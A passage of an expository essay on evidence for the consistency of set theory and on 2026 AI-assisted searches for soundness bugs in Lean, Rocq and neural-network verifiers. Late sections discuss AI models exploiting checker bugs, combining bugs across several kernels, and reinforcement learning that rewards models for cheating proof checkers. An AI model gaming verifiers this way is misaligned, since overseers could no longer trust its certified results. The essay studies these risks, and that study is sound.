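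A more serious problem is that the sample includes only contradictions that people found. If there had been ten inconsistent systems, the five in the table and five whose contradictions are too long for anyone to find, the historical record would look the same and the average would still be 3.8 years. But the true miss probability for a century would be about one half, so a century of failed searches would raise a credence of 0.9 only to 0.947, as in the earlier example. We can't tell from the record of failures how many such systems there are.

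The yearly chance probably also falls over time. Four of the five contradictions in the table come from paradoxes discovered around 1900. Logicians now test every new system against these paradoxes, mostly in its first few years. Ernst Zermelo and his successors chose the axioms of set theory partly to avoid them, so ZFC was bound to pass the quickest tests. The failures give little evidence about how fast people find other kinds of contradiction.

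A system's age is also a poor measure of how thoroughly people have tested it. Curry's axioms may have lasted two decades because few people were working on them. ZFC has had far more attention, but most of its users rely on only a small part of it, and they could miss a contradiction that depends on the rest. Frege, for example, needed Basic Law V mainly to derive one principle about counting, that two properties have the same number of instances if one can pair the instances off. Logicians later showed that this principle is enough to derive arithmetic, and that it is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is consistent. Mathematicians could therefore have derived arithmetic in Frege's way for centuries without meeting Russell's paradox.

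Participants in the online discussion *what accounts for your intuition that ZF and other systems for reasoning* make a similar point about set theory. One considers the absence of contradictions in work on three-dimensional spaces very weak evidence for ZF. Another agrees, because such results should need only a far weaker system, and says the only real evidence for ZF comes from set theorists' work with large cardinals.

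Ordinary mathematics tests the part of ZFC that it uses, but research on large cardinals provides a harder test. Any contradiction in ZFC is also a contradiction in ZFC with a large cardinal axiom, and people who study large cardinals constantly apply the ZFC axioms to enormous sets that other mathematicians never consider.

### Evidence from consequences

Russell held in 1907 that we accept axioms partly because of what follows from them, and in 1947 Gödel applied this view to new axioms of set theory. He thought an axiom could have so many verifiable consequences, and provide such powerful methods, that we should accept it as we would a well-established physical theory, even if it were not self-evident. The philosopher Penelope Maddy, who surveyed the arguments for set-theoretic axioms in 1988, calls such support extrinsic, as opposed to the intrinsic support that comes from the concept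 of a set.

True consequences alone are weak evidence that a system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false. They are stronger evidence when they have passed a test that could have shown them to be false. Each test passed is another failed search for a contradiction.

One such test involved infinite games. Two players take turns choosing 0 or 1 forever, forming the binary digits of a number. The first player wins if the number belongs to a given set A. Set theorists call A determined if one player has a winning strategy. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved that all closed sets, a simple kind of set, are determined, and asked whether all Borel sets are too. Borel sets are those built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

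In 1970 Donald Martin proved that every Borel game is determined, meaning that one of the two players has a winning strategy. His proof assumed the existence of a measurable cardinal, one of the simpler large cardinals defined by an elementary embedding. If someone had then disproved the result in ZFC, measurable cardinals would have been inconsistent with ZFC. Instead, Martin proved it in ZFC alone in 1975. This was only one test, but a serious one, because for five years nobody knew how it would turn out.

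Large cardinals also settle questions that ZFC leaves open. The projective sets are those obtained from open sets by taking complements and continuous images finitely many times. Early in the twentieth century, Nikolai Luzin asked whether every projective set has a well-defined length, and conjectured that nobody would ever know. ZFC does not decide the question, but the answer is yes under projective determinacy, the assumption that every projective set is determined.

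Martin and John Steel proved in 1985 that projective determinacy holds if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, which are much stronger than measurable ones. Two years later Woodin proved that projective determinacy is equivalent to the statement that, for every n, ZFC has a countable model of a certain well-behaved kind that contains at least n Woodin cardinals.

These theorems would hold even if Woodin cardinals were inconsistent, so they do not directly show that the axioms are consistent. But they connect two lines of research that began separately. If assuming some finite number of Woodin cardinals led to a contradiction, so would projective determinacy, and a contradiction in projective determinacy would refute the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals. Work on infinite games therefore also tests the large cardinal axioms, much as ordinary analysis tests PA.

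Set theorists have also tried to build detailed models of a universe with large cardinals. They start from Gödel's model L, which forms sets in stages and admits at each stage only those that a formula can define from earlier ones. L cannot contain a measurable cardinal, so they construct larger models of a similar kind. Such a model lets them study an axiom's consequences closely, which might well reveal a contradiction. But each new model has come with a proof that no stronger large cardinals can exist in it, so they can gather this kind of evidence only one level of strength at a time.

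Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom only four years after it was proposed, so specialists in this area can find contradictions when they exist. This makes the survival of the weaker axioms somewhat stronger evidence that they are consistent. But Kunen's proof works only for M = V, so it does not show that specialists would find a contradiction in the weaker axioms as quickly.

### Woodin's prediction

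Woodin predicts that nobody will have found a contradiction in projective determinacy by the year 3010. According to O'Connor, in *ZFC + Woodin Cardinals Consistent*, Woodin also predicted in a talk in Vienna that nobody would derive a contradiction from the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals within 10,000 years, and offered to resign his position if anyone did. O'Connor proposed the claim to a prediction market.

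Every theorem leads to a prediction. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, lets us predict that nobody will find a counterexample. But the proof reduces this to an older prediction, that the axioms Wiles used are consistent. Woodin argues that his own prediction is different, because no proof reduces it to anything people believed before about 1960. He thinks that if it succeeds, along with predictions about still stronger axioms, those who reject the infinite will need to explain that success.

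*The Transfinite Universe* (Woodin, 2011) describes a sceptic who regards the universe of sets as a fiction. Such a sceptic could accept that the prediction will succeed, because a system can be consistent and still have false theorems, as the "self-hating" theory does. The sceptic could also say that any contradiction is too hard to find. Woodin's prediction therefore supports the consistency of these axioms better than their truth. He says that confidence in their consistency should ultimately rest on a clear conception of the universe of sets, and he finds it troubling that the existing axioms leave basic questions open, such as how many real numbers there are.

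Woodin predicts that nobody will find a contradiction "by any means", which covers indirect arguments as well as direct searches. An example of an indirect argument is the earlier proof that an extension of PA is inconsistent, even though the shortest contradiction in that extension is too long to write down.

Even so, most of the evidence that Woodin's prediction could provide is still to come. Suppose someone gives projective determinacy an even chance of being consistent, and thinks that a contradiction, if there is one, has an even chance of being found by 3010. If none is found by then, their credence in its consistency will rise to two thirds. Set theorists have studied these axioms for only a few decades, which justifies a smaller increase.

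### Whether all strong theories lie on one line

Given two natural theories, one is almost always at least as strong as the other, meaning that a fixed base theory proves that if the first is consistent, so is the second. Set theorists often also cite this pattern as a sign that large cardinals are more than arbitrary inventions. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, quotes Friedman, who counts it among the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics, and Steel, who speaks of "one road upward". The pattern seems surprising because the axioms come from subjects as different as measure theory and graph colouring.

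Logicians have long known that some theories cannot be ranked by strength. There is a sentence such that adding it to PA and adding its negation give two theories, neither of which is at least as strong as the other. Defenders of the pattern dismiss such sentences as artificial, so Hamkins looks for more natural examples. In one, someone lists the axioms of ZFC but stops if the axioms listed so far prove that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent with Con(ZFC), this never happens, and the list contains exactly the axioms of ZFC. But ZFC cannot prove that the list never stops early, and the theory defined by this list counts as strictly weaker than ZFC. By varying the condition that stops the list, Hamkins obtains infinitely many versions of ZFC that cannot be ranked against each other.

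One can object that these versions differ only in nonstandard models. Hamkins replies that the same is true of all differences in consistency strength between consistent theories. He is right, but his examples seem unlikely to persuade people who care about which axioms to accept, because all the versions have the same axioms.

His doubts about the evidence for the pattern are more convincing. Set theorists created many large cardinal axioms by strengthening earlier ones, so it is no surprise that those can be ranked by strength. In other cases the ranking is unknown. For example, nobody knows how the strength of one supercompact cardinal compares with that of two strongly compact cardinals, though strongly compact cardinals are among the oldest kinds.

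Hamkins also argues that set theorists could not have found a counterexample with their usual methods. To show that neither of two theories S and T is at least as strong as the other, one needs a model in which S is consistent and T is not, and another in which the reverse holds. Consistency is a statement of arithmetic, so the two models must disagree about arithmetic. But set theorists usually compare theories by forcing, which adds new sets to a model, or by moving to a smaller model inside it, and neither method changes which arithmetical statements are true. A search that uses only these methods has a miss probability of 1, so its failure is not evidence that every pair of theories can be ranked.

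This criticism does not affect cases where set theorists have proved that two theories are equally strong. For example, the standard construction of a set with no well-defined length uses the axiom of choice. Robert Solovay and Saharon Shelah proved that the claim that choice is necessary there is exactly as strong as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, one of the smallest large cardinals. Hamkins accepts that such results are impressive, but thinks too few of them come from outside logic and set theory to establish a general pattern.

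These surprising results give some support to the idea that large cardinals measure something real, but much less than the length of the list of axioms suggests. Confidence that ZFC is consistent does not depend on the pattern, because a contradiction in ZFC would appear in every large cardinal theory built on it, whether or not those theories can be ranked in a single order.

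## The 2026 searches for a proof of False in Rocq and Lean

In 2026 people began using AI models to search for contradictions in proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) for writing and checking formal proofs. Many of these searches succeeded. A proof of False is a derivation of a contradiction that the program accepts. A search in March found no proof of False in Lean's official checker, but by late August Lean's developers had fixed eight soundness bugs. We can compare this failed search with the bugs it could have found, which nobody can do for PA or ZFC.

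### A bug in the program or a contradiction in the theory

Most of a proof assistant only helps people write proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, describes the kernel as a minimal implementation of Lean's logic. If the rest of Lean produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it, so users do not have to trust the much larger program around the kernel.

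Lean and Rocq both use versions of a type theory called the Calculus of Inductive Constructions. As in Martin-Löf's theories, proofs are elements of types, and False is a type with no elements. To check a proof, the kernel works out whether an expression belongs to the type the user claims. Users can define new types by listing the ways to construct their elements. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the next number after another natural number. The kernel has to check these *inductive* definitions carefully, because a badly formed one could provide an element of False.

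A proof of False can arise because the theory is contradictory, as Martin-Löf's first type theory was. Every correct kernel for that theory would then accept the proof, and the only remedy would be to change the theory. A proof of False can also arise when the program fails to follow a consistent theory, usually because someone left out a check. In that case, some step in the proof breaks the theory's rules, and the repair may take a few lines of code.

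Logicians have proved a good deal about the theories behind Rocq and Lean. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's type theory is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in Lean's theory would therefore imply one in set theory with some of the smallest large cardinals. But his proof was about Lean 3, and Broekhoff (2025) notes that Lean 4, officially released in 2023, added several extensions to the kernel.

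Carneiro has since written a second kernel, lean4lean, in Lean itself, so that people can prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs that parts of this kernel are correct. The work also exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. As of 2025, no one had checked the full consistency argument by computer.

The MetaRocq project has written a checker for a large part of Rocq's theory and proved in Rocq that the checker is correct. The proof assumes that every computation in the theory terminates. This assumption implies that the theory is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem Rocq could not prove the assumption unless Rocq were inconsistent.

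These results are about theories and about programs that researchers wrote to be verified. Most people run the official kernels, which are different programs and can contain bugs even if all these theorems are correct.

### Stérin's search

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, searched for proofs of False with hints from experts. In about 72 hours of compute, it produced seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, both alternative kernels for Lean.

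Bugs in the program could account for all seven proofs of False in Rocq, so the proofs do not show that Rocq's theory is contradictory. They also do not show that Lean's kernel is safer than Rocq's, because the hints for Rocq were more precise and gave the search a better chance of finding a bug there.

The results for the alternative kernels make a fairer comparison, because those programs check the same theory as the official one. nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, takes a different approach from the official kernel, according to *Checker "nanoda"* on Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests Lean kernels. *Checker "lean4lean"*, on the same site, says that Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the official C++ code and that the two probably share some bugs. Finding flaws in both programs showed that the method could work on a Lean kernel. But far more people use the official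 kernel and read its code, so any bugs left in it were probably harder to find.

Let the hypothesis be that the official kernel had no bug that would let through a proof of False, and suppose someone gave this a credence of 0.8 before the search. With a miss probability of 0.5, the earlier formula for failed searches raises the credence to

*0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89.*

With a miss probability of 0.9, the credence rises only to 0.8 / 0.98, or about 0.82. The search removes less than a tenth of the doubt, compared with almost half in the first case. Two people who disagreed only about the difficulty of the search would therefore end up with clearly different opinions.

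The experiment provides much less evidence about Lean's theory. A model that searches a kernel's code for missing checks is unlikely to find a contradiction in the theory itself, which needs no missing check. The miss probability for such contradictions was probably close to 1.

### What the search missed

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, a malicious metaprogram (a program that runs inside Lean and builds definitions or proofs) could use the bug to get a proof of False accepted. It would have to run in the same process as the kernel, where metaprograms could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from strangers.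 Comparator runs the submitted code in isolation and passes only the finished proof, as plain data, to the kernel.

A more serious bug came to light three days later. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

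Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described what followed in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to check some arguments in certain inductive definitions, which de Moura called an implementation bug rather than a hole in Lean's theory. Unlike Hulin's bug, this one could be exploited even against comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2.

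The bug was already in Lean during Stérin's search. Lean 4.28.0 came out on 17 February 2026, according to its release notes, about two weeks before Stérin's post. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* runs many kernels on an invalid proof based on the bug, and the official kernel of version 4.28.0 accepts it. Anyone who had raised their credence to 0.89 in March had moved towards a false conclusion. Their reasoning was still sound, since evidence can be misleading, but the outcome is evidence about the miss probability.

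Ordinary use could not have revealed this bug. Normally, the part of Lean that reads source code checks the arguments in such a definition and rejects bad ones before they reach the kernel. Only a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel can bypass this check. Years of honest work by mathematicians therefore had a miss probability of practically 1 for this bug. For the same reason, the bug casts hardly any doubt on the theorems they proved.

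More bugs followed quickly. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one further possible bug. Version 4.33.1, dated 21 August, fixed three more, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Lean's notes (2026) for that version describe them:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could make its answer to one question depend on which others it had already answered.
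- A test for whether an expression is a proposition answered "no" in some cases where the kernel should have rejected the expression outright.
- A counter could overflow and corrupt the computer's memory, though only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free RAM.

A logician studying Lean's type theory would not have found the third bug, because the theory has no counters or memory. All three bugs require a deliberately constructed input (Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, 2026).

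Some false proofs do not involve the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny proof that Lean marked as checked. The proof used a text-handling function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found the mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. A proof that relies on the results of compiled code needs an extra axiom, which Lean lists when a user asks what the theorem depends on. A reader would notice the problem from that list, but not from Lean's mark that the proof passed.

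### Learning from a miss

We now know that Lean's official kernel was flawed in March and that the search found nothing. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the probability of such a search missing a flaw was 0.5 or 0.9. A miss is 1.8 times as probable under the higher figure, so that person should now give the higher figure a probability of 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. The weighted average probability of a miss is then about 0.76. If a similar search of another kernel found nothing, a credence of 0.8 in that kernel's soundness would rise to about 0.84.

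The other bugs make the higher figure look more plausible. If all eight had been present in March, and the search had had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all eight would have been only 0.4 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of finding each bug, it would have been about 43 per cent. This calculation probably exaggerates, however, because some of the bugs may be newer than March or may have lain outside the scope of the search. The misses were also not independent, since a model that overlooks one kind of mistake will tend to overlook others like it.

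The miss probability in the formula is the chance of finding nothing in a flawed kernel, which is easy to confuse with the chance of missing a particular bug. A kernel with many bugs gives a search many chances to succeed, so a failed search is stronger evidence that a kernel does not have dozens of bugs than that it does not have a single obscure one.

The probability that a search misses a bug also depends on how good the searcher is, which anyone relying on a failed search needs to know. De Moura's postmortem mentions a hypothesis from Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, that the July discoveries came so close together because models strong enough to make them had just become available. If that is right, the March result was mainly evidence about bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 could find with those hints, and was not strong evidence about what a better model would find in July.

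### Measuring the miss probability in advance

The most direct way to estimate how often the search misses a bug is to plant some. Testers make twenty copies of a kernel, remove a different check from each, and have the model search all of them under the same conditions as the real search. If it finds a proof of False in fourteen, it has missed 30 per cent of the planted bugs. Someone who initially treated every miss rate as equally likely would then estimate the true rate as (6 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 32 per cent. The search may miss real bugs more often than this, because people plant bugs they can easily imagine, and a mature kernel's developers have probably already fixed most of those.

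Old versions of real kernels provide more realistic examples. One could give a model the kernel of Lean 4.28.0 and see whether it finds bug 14576, but the model may already have read about the bug. This problem came up in the Collatz case, where the proof that nanoda wrongly accepted used a bug that Jeremy Chen had reported shortly before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that his model had seen the report. A fair test must use bugs that became public only after the model's training ended and give the model no internet access.

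The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner opened in January 2026, is a growing collection of suitable bugs. In a February update to *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) counted five kernels and wrote that designing the tests had already exposed problems in two of them. He had also written a small kernel for the site and offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in it. By 28 November the site listed 36 entries, including kernels written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel of Lean 4.35.0 rejected all 97.

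A perfect score offers limited reassurance, because many of the invalid proofs come from bugs already found and fixed, and kernel developers can download the tests and work on their programs until they pass. The score shows that known mistakes have not returned, but it doesn't directly measure how many unknown ones remain or how well models can find them. The collection would be more useful for evaluating the models if someone matched each invalid proof with a kernel that accepts it, then counted how many of those kernels a model could break without seeing the proof.

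Another method compares the results of several searchers and needs no planted bugs. Suppose two teams search the same kernel separately. One finds six bugs, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs. Since it found five, the total is about ten. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain unfound. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

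This calculation does not work for the Lean bugs of 2026. Several people were searching, but the developers fixed each bug soon after someone reported it, so later searchers could not find it again. Both teams would need to search the same version and keep their results private until they had finished. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low, because teams using similar models tend to find the same bugs, and a large overlap makes it look as if few bugs remain.

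To compare proof assistants by their number of reported bugs, one needs to know the miss probability, which is the chance that a search misses a bug that exists. According to Carneiro's paper, nobody had reported a kernel bug in Lean 3, while Lean 4 had eight soundness fixes in about a month. But nobody searched Lean 3 with the models of 2026, so the difference may largely reflect how hard people looked rather than how well each system was made.

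Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, does not treat the Collatz affair as a victory for his own system. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that someone might find a terrible new one tomorrow. He criticizes Lean for how much its kernel has to do. Isabelle builds inductive definitions out of simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction cannot by itself produce a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, another system of this type, has only about 500 lines.

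I find kernel size more informative than a count of reported bugs. A small kernel has fewer places for a mistake, which justifies a higher credence before any search begins. It also lowers the probability that a search misses a mistake, because an expert can read 500 lines with care. Bug 14576 fits Paulson's criticism well, since it was in the kernel's treatment of inductive definitions.

### When a second checker helps

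People often guard against kernel bugs by checking proofs with a second kernel. Suppose each kernel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a faulty proof. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million. But kernels can share bugs. If the second kernel accepts a tenth of the faulty proofs that the first accepts, the chance is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

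The recent bugs give some idea of how often this happens:

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (14576) | Did not have this bug | Had the same bug |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the same false proof | Probably did not have this bug |
| Counter overflow | Not affected | Not reported |

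lean4lean had bug 14576 because its treatment of inductive definitions is a translation of the official code. nanoda is an independent program, yet it accepted the same false proof in one of the four cases. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a shared-failure rate of one in four would be far from independence.

The Arena's results show the same tendency. In late November, nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, with 29 wrong acceptances in total, or about 0.3 per test. If the errors had been spread at random, few tests would have had more than two wrong acceptances, but one had six. Some of those six kernels are closely related, such as the two versions of one called metalean, but at least four separate projects made the same mistake.

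Shared bugs can also arise when developers make new kernels match the official one. In February Breitner observed that nobody had a clear specification of what an external checker should do, and wondered whether it should just behave like the official kernel, even in strange corner cases. As long as that is the standard, the author of a new kernel has a reason to remove any difference from the official one, even where the new kernel is right.

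All these figures assume that faulty proofs arise by accident, but the Collatz disproof was constructed deliberately. Its false step was in a place that the official kernel never checked. nanoda did check that place, but an unrelated bug in the old version made it accept the step. An accidental error would almost never have run into both bugs, but someone who knew about them could build a proof that used both.

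Such a person can defeat both kernels only if each has a bug that the person can find and combine with the other, so the chance that a random faulty proof fools both is irrelevant. Suppose each kernel has such a bug with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Then the person can defeat both with a probability of up to 0.04, or 1 in 25, even though an accidental error might get through only once in a million proofs. If both bugs are already public and the user has not updated either program, the probability is close to 1.

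A second kernel still helps, because 0.04 is much less than 0.2. With five kernels and the same assumptions, the probability would be at most 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. De Moura similarly concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof.

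AI models can write new kernels quickly, but they can also search all of those kernels for bugs that together let a false proof through. Training may even encourage this search if it rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its proof. A set of kernels that gives excellent protection against a tired mathematician's mistakes may therefore give much less against a model that can try thousands of proofs.

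### A bet on the next false proof

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, sets out the terms of a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, two people who use formal methods. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and that experienced Lean users discuss for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Otherwise Thomas wins.

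Both expect people to find more soundness bugs and AI models to exploit them. Max argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, regularly produces models that cheat. He also argues that companies have strong reasons to use proof checkers to provide those rewards. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their Lean bugs because someone asked them to or because they were trying to cheat during training.

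Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, thinks experts would catch such a proof in time. To go unnoticed, a false proof has to look normal however it is inspected, and Lean offers many ways to inspect one. For example, when someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean immediately reports an error. Experts can also export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it without running any of its author's code. But he worries about a small flaw hidden in an enormous proof, since models can now produce millions of lines.

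So Max and Thomas mostly agree about the kernel and disagree about another miss probability, the chance that a group of alert experts will examine a false proof for two days and find nothing wrong. The Collatz disproof hardly tested this, because anyone who reviewed it could see that it was a cheat. According to the post, Kumar used it partly to draw attention to his company, which relies on a checker called Candle. Kumar helped to write Candle, and its developers have proved it correct.

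## Verifiers used on AI systems

Proof assistants are one kind of verifier, a program that certifies that something meets a stated requirement. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Researchers use verifiers on neural networks and on code that AI models write, and some propose using them to show that a whole AI system is safe. A verdict of "verified" is supposed to mean that no counterexample to the requirement exists, but an unsound verifier can give the same verdict when it has overlooked one. Users therefore have to judge how much the absence of known errors should raise their confidence in a verifier.

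### How a neural-network verifier works

A network that classifies images takes in pixel values, calculates a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. People may want to know whether the label stays the same for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. There are far too many such images to test. Let h(x) be the correct label's lead over its closest rival on input x. The verifier has to prove that

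*h(x) > 0 for every input x in the permitted region.*

Many verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, which starts from random inputs and repeatedly changes them to lower h. If the attack finds no counterexample, the verifier calculates bounds on h.

For example, let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so h(x) is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the property because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, when in fact they cannot both be positive. If the verifier splits the region at 0, one of the terms is 0 in each half, so h(x) is at least 0.5 throughout and the property holds.

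Large networks can need an enormous number of splits, so verifiers often run out of time before reaching a result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Three of the thirteen verifiers answered all 186 questions in one test set, which covers small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with much tighter bounds than those in the example.

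### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 has one binary digit too many and gets rounded. Calculating 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that ignores such rounding errors can certify a false property. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to find inputs that refute a verifier's claims.

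A verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still certify a property that the network lacks when it runs. The proof is usually about an ideal network that calculates exactly, while the real network rounds its results, often in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. Each verifier certified some properties that failed in at least one environment. Ordinary networks aren't built this way, so rounding matters mainly for inputs where h(x) is already close to zero. But someone who supplies both the network and the proof could exploit the difference between exact and rounded calculation.

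One remedy is to hold the environment constant and verify the calculation exactly as it will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes this approach and provides 912 test problems on network code. The networks have up to 170,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

### Planting counterexamples

Verifiers often check each other, since a counterexample from one refutes a certificate from another. This check misses an unsound certificate when nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every property in one set of tests, and no other program refuted any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

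Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a better test. They train networks to make a mistake at one chosen input near the edge of the permitted region, and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attack each network much harder than a verifier normally would, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and keep only the planted counterexamples that the attacks miss, which leaves 206 in 26 networks. They mix these with properties that have no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume the answer is always "false".

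| Verifier | Planted cases wrongly certified | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Up to 10 of 206 | Error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | Up to 10 of 206 | The same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | |

The shared library assumed that two settings of an averaging layer were always equal, and gave wrong bounds when they differed. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. As with the Lean kernels that share code, agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have ruled out this error.

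PyRAT made no errors on the 186 planted cases it could process, but these cases barely tested its soundness because it neither certified nor refuted any of them. There were also fewer than 206 independent tests, because one bug accounted for all the errors of two verifiers. Planting more counterexamples in these networks would not reveal a bug in how a verifier handles a type of layer that none of them contains.

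According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench case in that year's contest had a counterexample. The 2026 version had 60 cases. Five verifiers each certified 14 of them, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others and received one penalty. Counterexamples designed to be hard to find may become easier to find, so testers need to keep making new ones.

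### What the 2026 competition could check

The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. When verifiers return different verdicts, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its limits exactly. If the network's output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the result could not count against another verifier's certificate.

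Eight of the thirteen verifiers received penalties, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These totals include both false certificates and violations reported without a valid counterexample. On a separate set of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks, four verifiers solved every puzzle correctly.

Other tests still have the gap that SoundnessBench addresses. In 2026, a verifier called ACT certified all 200 properties in the 2023 test set that had exposed the weakness of cross-checking, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT may well be right, but because nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, the competition had no independent check on the properties that no other verifier could certify.

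### Certificates that others can check

A verifier can also supply a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this to the verifier Marabou. The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. At the end of each branch, the conditions for a counterexample are a list of linear inequalities, and the proof shows how to combine them into a contradiction. For instance, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 add up to x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts x + y ≤ 1. The checker only has to go through the tree and do the sums. If a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the sums do not produce a contradiction and the check fails.

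A proof that no counterexample exists can be enormous, while a counterexample is short. If such proofs could always be reasonably short, that would settle a major open question in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes unnecessary steps from proofs, which made them 37 to 82 per cent smaller but verification 7 to 20 per cent slower.

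*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that users of certificates need to trust only the checker. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), the first checker for Marabou's proofs was itself a C++ program that might mishandle rounding. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new one in a proof assistant and proved it sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Their proof relies on the proof assistant, but far more people test a proof assistant than a specialised checker. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require certificates.

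Certificates would also help with general-purpose solvers, which many verification tools use for the hard reasoning. These tools use the solver to check whether any input makes a program go wrong, and treat the result "unsatisfiable" as a proof that none does. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error in a leading solver, cvc5. It reported that 2a + b = 4 has no solution in a certain number system, although a = 2 and b = 0 is one, because it assumed without checking that a and b were single bits, which can only be 0 or 1. TBTL found the error while testing its own verification tool and fixed it by moving six lines of code. cvc5 adopted the fix on 27 February 2026. Until then, a tool that used this part of cvc5 could have declared a faulty program safe.

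### Guaranteed safe AI

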